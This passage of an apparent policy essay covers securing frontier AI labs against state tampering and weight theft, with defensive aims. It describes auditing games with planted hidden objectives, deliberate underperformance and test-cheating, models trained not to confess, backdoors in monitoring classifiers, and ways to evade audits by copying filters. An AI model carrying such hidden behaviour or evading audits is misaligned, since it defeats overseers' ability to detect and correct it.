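In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. Three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues. In another game that year, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who saw only the models' answers could not tell which models were deliberately underperforming.

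In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, also Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that there was something to find. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

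| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

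Tools that read or changed a model's internal activations raised the average success rate only from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by about four percentage points. The agents often followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent never worked out that the model was cheating on programming tests. A stronger agent might do better than Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025.

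How the researchers planted the flaw mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate was 51% for the easiest group and 22% for the hardest, although both contained the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which group is more like a real case.

### Would a state's work be harder to find?

A state's backdoor would probably be harder to find than these. The researchers planted most of their flaws with a short burst of narrow training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit. The triggers are also often artificial. In one trial described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), both the triggers and the responses were random sentences. A state could choose a trigger that occurs naturally in its target's work, and spread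 the poisoned data over several stages of training so that each stage looks harmless.

An attacker could also target the monitoring systems. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that screens a model's conversations. Many of the filters and auditors described above are AI models themselves, so a lab has to protect their training as well.

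Attackers face difficulties too. The lab keeps training the model after the tampering, which may remove the backdoor. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who acts in the ninth month of a year-long training run and has to hope that the loyalty survives the last three. Waiting until the end of the run only partly solves this, because labs continue to update models after release. The attacker would also want some sign that the tampering had worked, and the lab might find that sign too. If the lab learns the attacker's method, it can use it on one of its own models and study the traces it leaves.

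Above all, an attacker outside the lab cannot test an attack against the lab's full set of filters and audits beforehand. They have one attempt against tests they haven't seen, and failure could expose the whole operation. The academic attackers had an easier task because they could keep trying until something worked.

This protection weakens the longer an intruder stays, because they could copy the filters, the audit code and a recent checkpoint, then refine their tampering on their own machines until the model passes. Forethought therefore suggests restricting knowledge of how the filters and audits work, even within the company. A lab could also write some of its tests only after training has finished, on machines that the training staff can't reach.

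If the lab saves its checkpoints and training data, it can also keep testing them after release, even once logs have expired, using detectors that didn't exist when the model was trained. But an audit protects customers only if they receive the audited model, and Forethought suspects that frontier labs cannot yet reliably prevent someone from swapping it for another.

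## Attestation and signed records of the training pipeline

To prevent a swap after the audit, a lab has to check both the model's files and the software that runs them. Attestation helps check the software, because a machine's hardware produces signed evidence of what the machine has loaded. The lab can sign the model's files and keep a tamper-evident record of how it made them.

Both methods rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash, that is usually 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

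### How a machine gets the key to the weights

Suppose a lab encrypts its stored weights and keeps the key on a separate server, called the verifier. Many servers contain a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which makes the following check possible.

1. When the machine starts, code built into it hashes the firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware) before running it.
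2. The firmware hashes the next program before running it, and so on up to the software that serves the model.
3. The TPM combines each hash with all the earlier ones: new value = H(old value, latest hash). Software can add to this value but cannot set it directly.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The TPM signs that number together with its final value, so an intruder cannot reuse an old answer.
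5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with a list of approved ones. If it finds a match, it releases the key.

If an intruder has altered the firmware to survive reboots, the final value changes at the next start. The machine doesn't get the key, and the refusal can alert the security team. A lab that restarted its machines every week would measure such a change within seven days, even if the intruder had avoided detection on the network.

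The measurements describe only what the machine loaded, so they don't change if an intruder takes over a running program through a flaw. Machines can also fail the check for innocent reasons, mainly updates that nobody has added to the approved list. If 0.1% of a lab's 50,000 machines had such an update, 50 would fail, and staff might get used to letting them through.

### Encrypted memory

A machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and on an ordinary server anyone who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. In a cloud data centre, anyone who controls the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can also read them.

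Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP address this by encrypting a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the processor. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it can read only encrypted data. The processor also signs the measurements, as a TPM would.

Most of a model's calculations happen on GPUs, which need protection too. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered a mode that encrypts data travelling between the CPU and GPU and blocks outside access to the GPU's own memory. The GPU signs its own attestation report, so the verifier should check both this report and the CPU's before releasing the key.

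In principle, a cloud company's employees could then maintain the machines that run a model without being able to read its weights, so it would matter much less whether they count as insiders.

One weakness of attestation is that it identifies the software on a machine but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could silently divert a connection that uses attestation, so that the client checked a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A lab could make this attack harder by accepting key requests only from inside its own network.

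### Forged attestation reports

In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on encrypted memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, used a device inserted between a server's memory modules and their sockets. Both exploited the fact that identical data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result while the key stays the same. An attacker can use these repetitions to extract secrets.

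Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks fall outside the protection these products offer. That limit is reasonable for a locked data centre, but it weakens the claim that customers don't need to trust the operator. According to *TEE Anchor*, a fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware, so existing chips will remain exposed.

Researchers disclosed further attacks in 2026, and two of them need no physical access.

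| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical access | Extracts secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Physical access | Extracts secrets, including a key behind Intel TDX's attestation |
| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors | May 2026 | Software only | Extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key |
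| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Reads and changes protected memory, or forges reports, on AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Physical access | Interferes with protected machines on Intel and AMD, and forges reports on Intel TDX |

The software attacks matter most when the intruder works from abroad. *Mior* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor, as a state would after breaking into a cloud company's management systems. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the paper on EPYC Milan, calls the protection of such root secrets the "absolute cornerstone" of this kind of computing. A software update cannot replace a secret built into the chip, so a lab that suspects somebody has extracted one should stop accepting reports from that chip.

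Physical attacks have also become more practical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) describes a small, cheap device that someone can install in minutes. Earlier devices for the same type of memory were easier to notice because they were bulky and slowed the memory down. Guards and cameras would stop most outsiders, but a bribed technician or a supplier could still reach the machines.

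If the verifier accepts reports from any genuine chip, an attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key and sign false reports without tampering with the lab's own machines. The lab should therefore keep a list of the machines it has installed and accept reports only from their chips. A forged report that passes this check raises no alarm, so the lab still needs to monitor which machines request the key that is released after a report passes, and what they do afterwards.

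### Following one checkpoint

Suppose a lab wants to protect a checkpoint saved after 90,000 training steps. The checkpoint has many files, totaling one terabyte.

The training machine hashes every file, lists the hashes and then hashes the list, which produces a single number that identifies the entire checkpoint. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 17 minutes, or much less if many processor cores share the work.

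**Signing.** A signing service signs that number with a private key that never leaves the service. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot create a new one. The service should accept requests only from training machines that have passed attestation. Free tools exist for this step, including one the Open Source Security Foundation released in 2025.

The lab adds the hash and signature to an append-only log. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry, so an altered entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next one. The lab regularly sends the latest hash to an outside organisation. If an intruder rewrote the whole log, its hashes would not match the outside copies.

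A signed provenance record lists the hashes of the previous checkpoint, the training data and the code, the machines' attestation reports, and the names of the people who approved the run. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from.

If an intruder trains a corrupted version of the model elsewhere and saves it under the checkpoint's name, the signature will not match the file's hash. The next machine to load the file computes the hash, detects the mismatch and stops.

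| What the intruder does next | What still exposes the swap |
|---|---|
| Copies the old signature onto the new file | The signature belongs to a different hash |
| Signs the new file with a stolen key | The log has no entry for it |
| Adds an entry to the log | No training run produced the file |
| Invents a provenance record | The attestation reports are missing or do not match |
| Rewrites the log | The outside copy of the latest hash differs |

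If machines check the signature on the model weights before loading them, the lab could catch a swap at the next load, rather than months later when customers notice odd behaviour. The check has to run on every machine, in software that the intruder cannot change, which is why signing works best together with attestation. A signature made with a stolen key would still pass the check, so the lab also has to look for missing or unexpected log entries.

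Labs often convert a model to a more compact format before serving it to customers. This produces a new file with a new hash, so the conversion needs its own provenance record. Without that record, nothing would connect the released file to the one the lab audited.

None of this reveals theft. Copying a checkpoint leaves its hash and signature exactly as they were.

### The xz Utils backdoor

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed a particular file. The file may still contain a mistake or a backdoor, and the person who signed it may be the attacker.

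In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, and gradually became one of its maintainers. In February 2024, Tan released a version with a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers. Tan had the authority to publish releases and signed this one, so the signature was valid.

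Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. When he announced it on 29 March 2024, it had been publicly available for 34 days and had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Tan had been working on the project for almost two and a half years. As with FireEye's alert about a phone, the discovery depended on somebody looking into a small oddity.

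Reproducible builds are a partial defence against this sort of attack. Programmers arrange the build process so that the same source code always produces the same program, bit for bit. Independent groups can then build the program and compare hashes. This would have helped in the SolarWinds case, because an independent build from the clean source code would not have matched the program that customers received.

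It would have helped less with xz. Tan had hidden most of the backdoor in test files in the public code repository, but the script that activated it was only in the packaged release. Anyone who built the program from that package would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra script. However, such packages normally contained some generated files missing from the repository, so a difference alone was not suspicious. If Tan had put the script in the repository as well, the two would have matched.

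A provenance record has the same limits. If an intruder adds poisoned examples to a dataset before the lab hashes it, the record will be complete and accurate, but the model will still have a backdoor. An authorised insider can also sign such a dataset, though requiring two people to approve it makes this harder.

The record becomes much more useful once somebody discovers that a dataset was poisoned, because it lists every checkpoint that descends from that dataset. The lab then knows which other checkpoints are still clean and which customers to warn.

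### Recomputing part of a training run

Checking a reproducible build means rebuilding the program, which takes minutes or hours, but repeating an entire frontier training run would roughly double its cost. A lab can instead rerun short intervals between saved checkpoints, using the recorded data, code and random numbers, and compare the results with those checkpoints.

Repeating a training run from its records catches tampering that the records omit. For example, an intruder who controlled the training machines might feed the model extra data or edit the weights directly. A repeat that used only the recorded data would end with different weights.

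Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and cost $78 million, the reported figure for GPT-4. If the lab picks the intervals at random, its chance of checking at least one tampered interval is:

| Share repeated | Cost | 1 interval tampered with | 10 intervals | 50 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.8 million | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | $3.9 million | 5% | 40% | 93% |
| 10% | $7.8 million | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |

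Random checks work well against tampering spread over many intervals but poorly against a single edit. The lab can improve its chances by also rerunning intervals in which the weights changed unusually and the last few before release. If it makes these checks while training continues, it could discover the tampering within days and lose little work.

The table assumes that the lab recognises a tampered interval whenever it checks one. Rounding differences between chips make tampering harder to recognise, because they can grow over thousands of training steps. Checking short intervals reduces the problem, and forcing the chips to calculate in a fixed order can remove it, though this slows the calculation somewhat. If the lab still has to accept small mismatches, a very small edit could go undetected.

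The repeat of the training also needs separate machines with independently checked software. If the lab used the same compromised software, it might reproduce the tampering and conclude that everything was fine. Even a perfect repeat would not expose poisoned data already in the records, because the same data produces the same backdoor.

I would prioritize signing and attestation over recomputation, which costs far more and depends on the records that signing protects.

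### The December 2026 warnings

The signatures described above are secure only if nobody can work out a private key from its public key. On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) told operators of the US government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. In a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, the NSA said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

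Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a little more detail on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. The official post-quantum standards were unaffected, and both companies said they would move their own systems to these newer standards by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

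These weaknesses are unrelated to the research Anthropic published on 30 November on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people were confusing the two, and that outside cryptographers did not consider the lattice result a threat to cryptography in use.

The best public clue about the affected algorithms is the NSA's list of what organisations should look for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the list includes elliptic curves, the mathematical basis of many modern signatures, except for two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. It omits RSA, an older method. Valsorda inferred that curves of about 256 bits, including the widely used P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

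That inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the advice does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken, and that none was approved for national security systems anyway. The list might therefore partly restate old policy. Soghoian reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, while cautioning that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised assuming that RSA was at risk too.

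A weakness in P-256 would expose Intel's TDX more than AMD's SEV-SNP or Nvidia's GPUs, because TDX has used P-256 to sign its reports and the other two have used P-384. An attacker who could calculate the private key could sign a false attestation report without any of the hardware attacks above, and the verifier could not tell it from a real one.

A lab can replace some of these keys much more easily than others.

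| What the key does | Where it is | Can the lab replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs checkpoints and log entries | The lab's signing service | Yes, and it can sign the old records again |
| Signs a TPM's measurements | The TPM | Only with a method the chip supports |
| Signs a processor's or GPU's reports | Derived from a secret in the chip | No, though the manufacturer may be able to change the method with an update |
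| Checks the first firmware a chip loads | Often fixed in the chip | Usually only by replacing the hardware |

Keys fixed in the chip are the most worrying, because everything that loads later depends on them. The NSA warns that these foundations "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" and tells organisations to plan to replace hardware where necessary. If an attacker could forge a manufacturer's signature, the chip would accept malicious firmware as genuine. Attestation might still record the firmware's unfamiliar hash, unless that firmware took the measurements itself.

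Replacements are arriving slowly. Ivezic reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026) that post-quantum signatures lag behind post-quantum key exchange, which is already in products. Buyers have had a definition of a post-quantum TPM only since August, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026). Microsoft plans to make post-quantum checks of startup software the default in Windows in 2028, according to Linington's *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot*. Labs are buying enormous numbers of chips, and those they install before post-quantum versions are available could remain in use for years.

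In the meantime, a lab can sign each checkpoint with both an old and a post-quantum method and require both signatures to be valid. It can also rely more on the outside copy of its log. Nothing published so far suggests that the weaknesses affect hash functions, so a hash stored last year where an intruder cannot reach it would still expose a changed file, even if every signature from that year could now be forged.

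Replacing keys cannot protect data that someone has already recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a state recorded a transfer of weights between two data centres, and the connection relied on one of the affected methods, it might eventually recover the weights without entering the lab's network, so the lab would have no intrusion to detect.

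## What detection time means for weight security levels

RAND's security levels include many of the controls described so far, such as decoys, two-person approval, encrypted memory and limits on outgoing data. But RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop. A lab could meet every requirement of a level and still not know how long an intruder who got through would stay hidden.

### What levels 3, 4 and 5 require

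The table gives some of the main measures that RAND lists. Each level also includes everything from the levels below it.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Staff review samples of sensitive activity, and software looks for anomalies | Hardware stops anyone editing the logs, and any unfamiliar communication raises an alert | Staff inspect every device on the isolated network, for example weekly |
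| Access | At most 20 people can copy the weights, and two people approve changes to sensitive code | Staff with direct access go through checks like those for US nuclear weapons personnel | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Hardware | Separate machines for the weights | Encrypted memory, and cables that limit outgoing data | A completely isolated network, or special modules that cannot output the weights |
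| Testing | A well-funded outside team gets the code and an employee's login | Software inside the protected zone constantly tries to send data out | A dedicated team searches for unknown software flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others fail. For Level 3, RAND also requires a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the company's staff if that is more. Level 4 requires about 100, including at least ten with first-hand experience of state hackers.

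Some of these measures are controversial. RAND reports that many experts think decoys are ineffective, and that the experts it consulted argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called the limits incredibly useful, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

RAND attaches times to some requirements. At level 3, for example, staff might check the premises for intruders every hour, install critical updates on their devices within two days, and go through screening every six months if they have access to the weights. But RAND gives no deadline for noticing an intruder, and its monitoring requirements do not specify how long to keep logs.

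The lack of a detection deadline matters because even level 4 should stop only "most" standard state operations. If a lab stops 90% of them and faces five a year, the chance that at least one gets through that year is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Two labs could both be at level 4 even if one would notice such an intruder within a week and the other only after two years.

### What later work adds to level 5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard based on RAND's outline of level 5. The task force behind it wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on slow work, such as constructing buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features. Contributors thanked in the draft include the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, though this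 does not imply that they endorse all of it.

The draft puts development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, where machines run only approved and signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to be low enough to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". If the limit works, an intruder could stay hidden for years without getting the weights out over the network.

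The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately leaves the enclave. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing a model's written reasoning before sending out its answers. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

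The draft also covers tampering, which RAND's levels largely leave out. It requires new outside data to be kept isolated until software and people have checked it. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing method reliably detects data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker.

The public cannot reach any part of the network, so a lab could not use it to serve customers over the internet. RAND likewise said that companies needed more research before they could run a public service at level 5. Detection would therefore still matter a great deal for the models that earn most of a lab's money today.

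### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, says the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

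Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but the lack of access could have made the rating either too low or too high, because an outsider may not know about some of a company's controls or which ones have failed.

Anthropic's own account suggests a rating a little below level 3. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. By RAND's standard, a level 3 lab is likely to stop insiders. A lab whose safeguards aren't designed to stop the most dangerous ones has probably not fully reached that level, regardless of what the assessors could see.

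The best public evidence about OpenAI's security is Hacktron's break-in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small firm. A lab at level 3 should be able to stop a much larger team with months to work. However, OpenAI may protect its weights better than the code that Hacktron reached.

Google DeepMind does not appear in the press accounts of the ratings. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes security at frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to level 3. That is weak evidence about any one company, and Google's long experience defending against state attackers could put it ahead of the other two.

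### The central scenario with better controls

The central scenario assumes that half of state intrusions are easy to detect, with a 1.39% chance of detection per day, and half are hard, with a 0.17% chance. The table below adds four controls. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of them raises the daily chance of detection at an AI lab, so the increases are assumptions. Each increase applies to both kinds of intrusion.

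| Control | Assumed increase in daily chance of detection (percentage points) | Still hidden after a year | Average releases exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27% | 2.7 |
| Collecting and reading logs from edge devices | 0.10 | 19% | 1.8 |
| Four varied threat hunts a year | 0.18 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Attestation, with weekly restarts | 0.05 | 22% | 2.1 |
| Insider controls | 0.03 | 24% | 2.3 |
| All four | 0.36 | 7% | 1.0 |

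The figure for hunts assumes each hunt has a 15% chance of finding the intruder. Attestation gets a smaller increase because it catches only intruders who alter the software that machines load. Insider controls get the smallest increase because most state intrusions probably don't involve an employee, and spies have often gone undetected for years.

With all four controls, the overall median detection time falls from 120 days to 68, mostly because hard intrusions are detected sooner. The controls add 0.36 percentage points to the daily chance of detection, which triples it for a hard intrusion but raises it by only about a quarter for an easy one.

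If every control were half as effective, 14% of intrusions would still last more than a year. The calculation also assumes that the controls work independently and that every intruder eventually gets caught. Suppose instead that 10% of intruders, all from the hard group, can evade all four controls and never get caught. The share hidden after a year would then fall from 32% to 16%, and improving these controls further could not bring it below 10%.

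### Time to detect and time to steal

Detection prevents the theft of a model only if the lab finds and stops the intruder before the copy is complete:

time to detect + time to respond < time to reach the weights + time to copy them

Limits on outgoing data lengthen the last of these. RAND gives several examples of suitable limits. Because a thief can compress the weights, and part of some models might be enough to provide dangerous abilities, RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file's current size. For a one-terabyte model, its example limits would have these effects:

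| Example limit | Time to copy the whole file | Time to copy a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3: 50 researchers' accounts, each allowed 1 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |
| Level 4: 5% of the file's size a year, over all connections | 20 years | 2 years |
| Level 5: 50 GB a month in total, including drives carried out by hand | 20 months | 2 months |

The level 3 figures assume that the thief controls all 50 accounts. RAND also suggests limiting the level 3 total to 1% of the file's size a year, which is much stricter and hard to reconcile with 50 accounts. A level 5 lab has to meet the level 4 limit as well as its own, even though the level 5 limit looks looser. Most of its 50 GB would therefore have to leave on physical media, with several people's approval.

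The next table gives the chance of catching a hard-to-detect intruder before they finish copying the weights, assuming they start on the first day. In the last column, close monitoring of the systems that hold the weights adds a 10% chance of detection on each day of copying.

| Time to copy | Central scenario | With the four controls | With close monitoring as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10% |
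| 10 days | 2% | 5% | 67% |
| 2 months | 10% | 28% | Over 99% |
| 2 years | 72% | 98% | Over 99% |

If a thief can copy the weights in a day, even tripling the daily chance of detection hardly helps. Slowing the theft to two months, with the same daily chance of detection, raises the chance of catching it from 0.2% to 10%. That 10% is probably too high, because a slow transfer is less conspicuous than a fast one. The biggest gains come from combining a limit on transfer speed with close monitoring. Even with a 1% daily chance of detection, the lab would stop 61% of two-month thefts.

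An intruder may also need time to find the weights. If finding them takes two months and copying them takes a day, the four controls give the lab about a 28% chance of detecting the intruder in time, roughly the same as if the copying took two months. Ordinary monitoring of the office network could then prevent a theft that monitoring at the border would detect too late.

Slow copying also leaves more time to respond. In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping its agents after the alert that finally made it act. In that time, a thief copying a terabyte a day would take about 230 GB, more than twice the 100 GB they might need. A thief copying 50 GB a month would take less than half a gigabyte.

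Once a thief has copied a model, faster detection can't undo that loss, but it can still protect later models. The four controls more than halve the number of releases exposed on average, even though they would rarely stop a thief who could copy the current model in a day.

### Adding detection to the levels

RAND or a regulator could add detection requirements without redesigning the scale. Timed exercises would be the most informative. Level 3 already requires testing by an outside team with an employee's login, so that team could also try to copy a dummy weight file and record how long the security staff took to stop the attempt. Level 4 labs already have to attempt such thefts themselves, but RAND treats the attempts as tests of whether data can get out and doesn't require labs to time the staff's response.

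Tying the pass mark to the time needed to steal the weights would make more sense than setting a fixed one, such as 30 days, which would be too strict for some labs and too lax for others. A lab whose limits make a theft take at least two months might have to stop the testers within 20 days, while a lab without limits would have to stop them within hours.

A handful of exercises is too few to prove that a lab detects intrusions well, though it can reveal that the lab detects them poorly. If the staff catch the testers in all five exercises, the lab can be 95% confident only that it would catch such testers at least 55% of the time. To show a catch rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, it would have to catch them in all of 29 exercises.

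A minimum period for keeping logs would be cheaper and easier to check. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. In the central scenario without the extra controls, only 14% of hard-to-detect intrusions would end within that time, compared with 72% within two years. Keeping logs for two years would therefore make it much easier to find out what an intruder took.

RAND's monitoring rule should be more precise about edge devices. Level 3 requires constant monitoring of every device on the network, down to printers and thermostats, so it should already cover VPN gateways. But many BRICKSTORM victims had no complete list of their appliances, and a lab that monitors every device on an incomplete list could honestly report 100% coverage. The standard should therefore require an outsider to search the network for devices and then measure what share of them send logs to the security team.

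### Objections to a detection standard

The comparison of stealing and detection times supports putting prevention ahead of detection for weights, which cannot be recovered once stolen. A lab choosing between a strict limit on outgoing data and a faster security team should generally choose the limit. But the limit would do little to protect a training method that fits in a short message, and it would not stop an intruder from altering training data inside the enclave. It is also hardest to impose on models that serve the public, so a lab has to rely much more on detecting intruders for those models.

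Labs could also game the measures by warning their staff before an exercise, hiring weak testers, or counting any vague alert as a detection. An outside body could prevent much of this by choosing the testers and the date and telling only one or two people at the lab. A detection should count only when somebody stops the testers, so an alert like OpenAI's in June would not qualify. The standard should also measure more than the median detection time, which reveals little about patient intruders.

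Publishing the results could help attackers choose the weakest lab. The labs could instead give exact detection times to a regulator in confidence and publish only whether they passed, though customers would then learn less.

The concern about slowing research applies more to prevention than to detection. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that better security would require isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and less access for employees, and warns that these measures could slow model development. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity and collaboration. Keeping logs for longer and running exercises would take money and the security team's time, but most researchers would hardly notice either, though they would notice close monitoring of staff.

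### Who could require it

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Mehta. Existing laws give governments some power over labs' security but do not set a deadline for detection.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Anthropic says it addresses in separate compliance documents, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. The law does not require a detection target, but a lab that included one would have to keep to it. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and a lab does not have to report a theft it hasn't discovered.

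The European Union's AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators could read that to require exercises and log retention, without new legislation.

In the United States, a federal requirement would probably need a new law. The bills pending in Congress would help most if they let an agency set security standards, choose the outside testers and see the results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with a reporting requirement. Companies would have to tell the government how they protect their weights and training, and the rules could become stricter as models became more capable. These reports could easily include exercise results. The government could also share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which Rosen argues would benefit labs.

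The standards could be revised sooner than any legislature could act. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues already requires tests of whether data can leave the network, but each lab chooses how often to run them. A later version could set how often labs run the tests and require them to record how long their staff took to notice each test.
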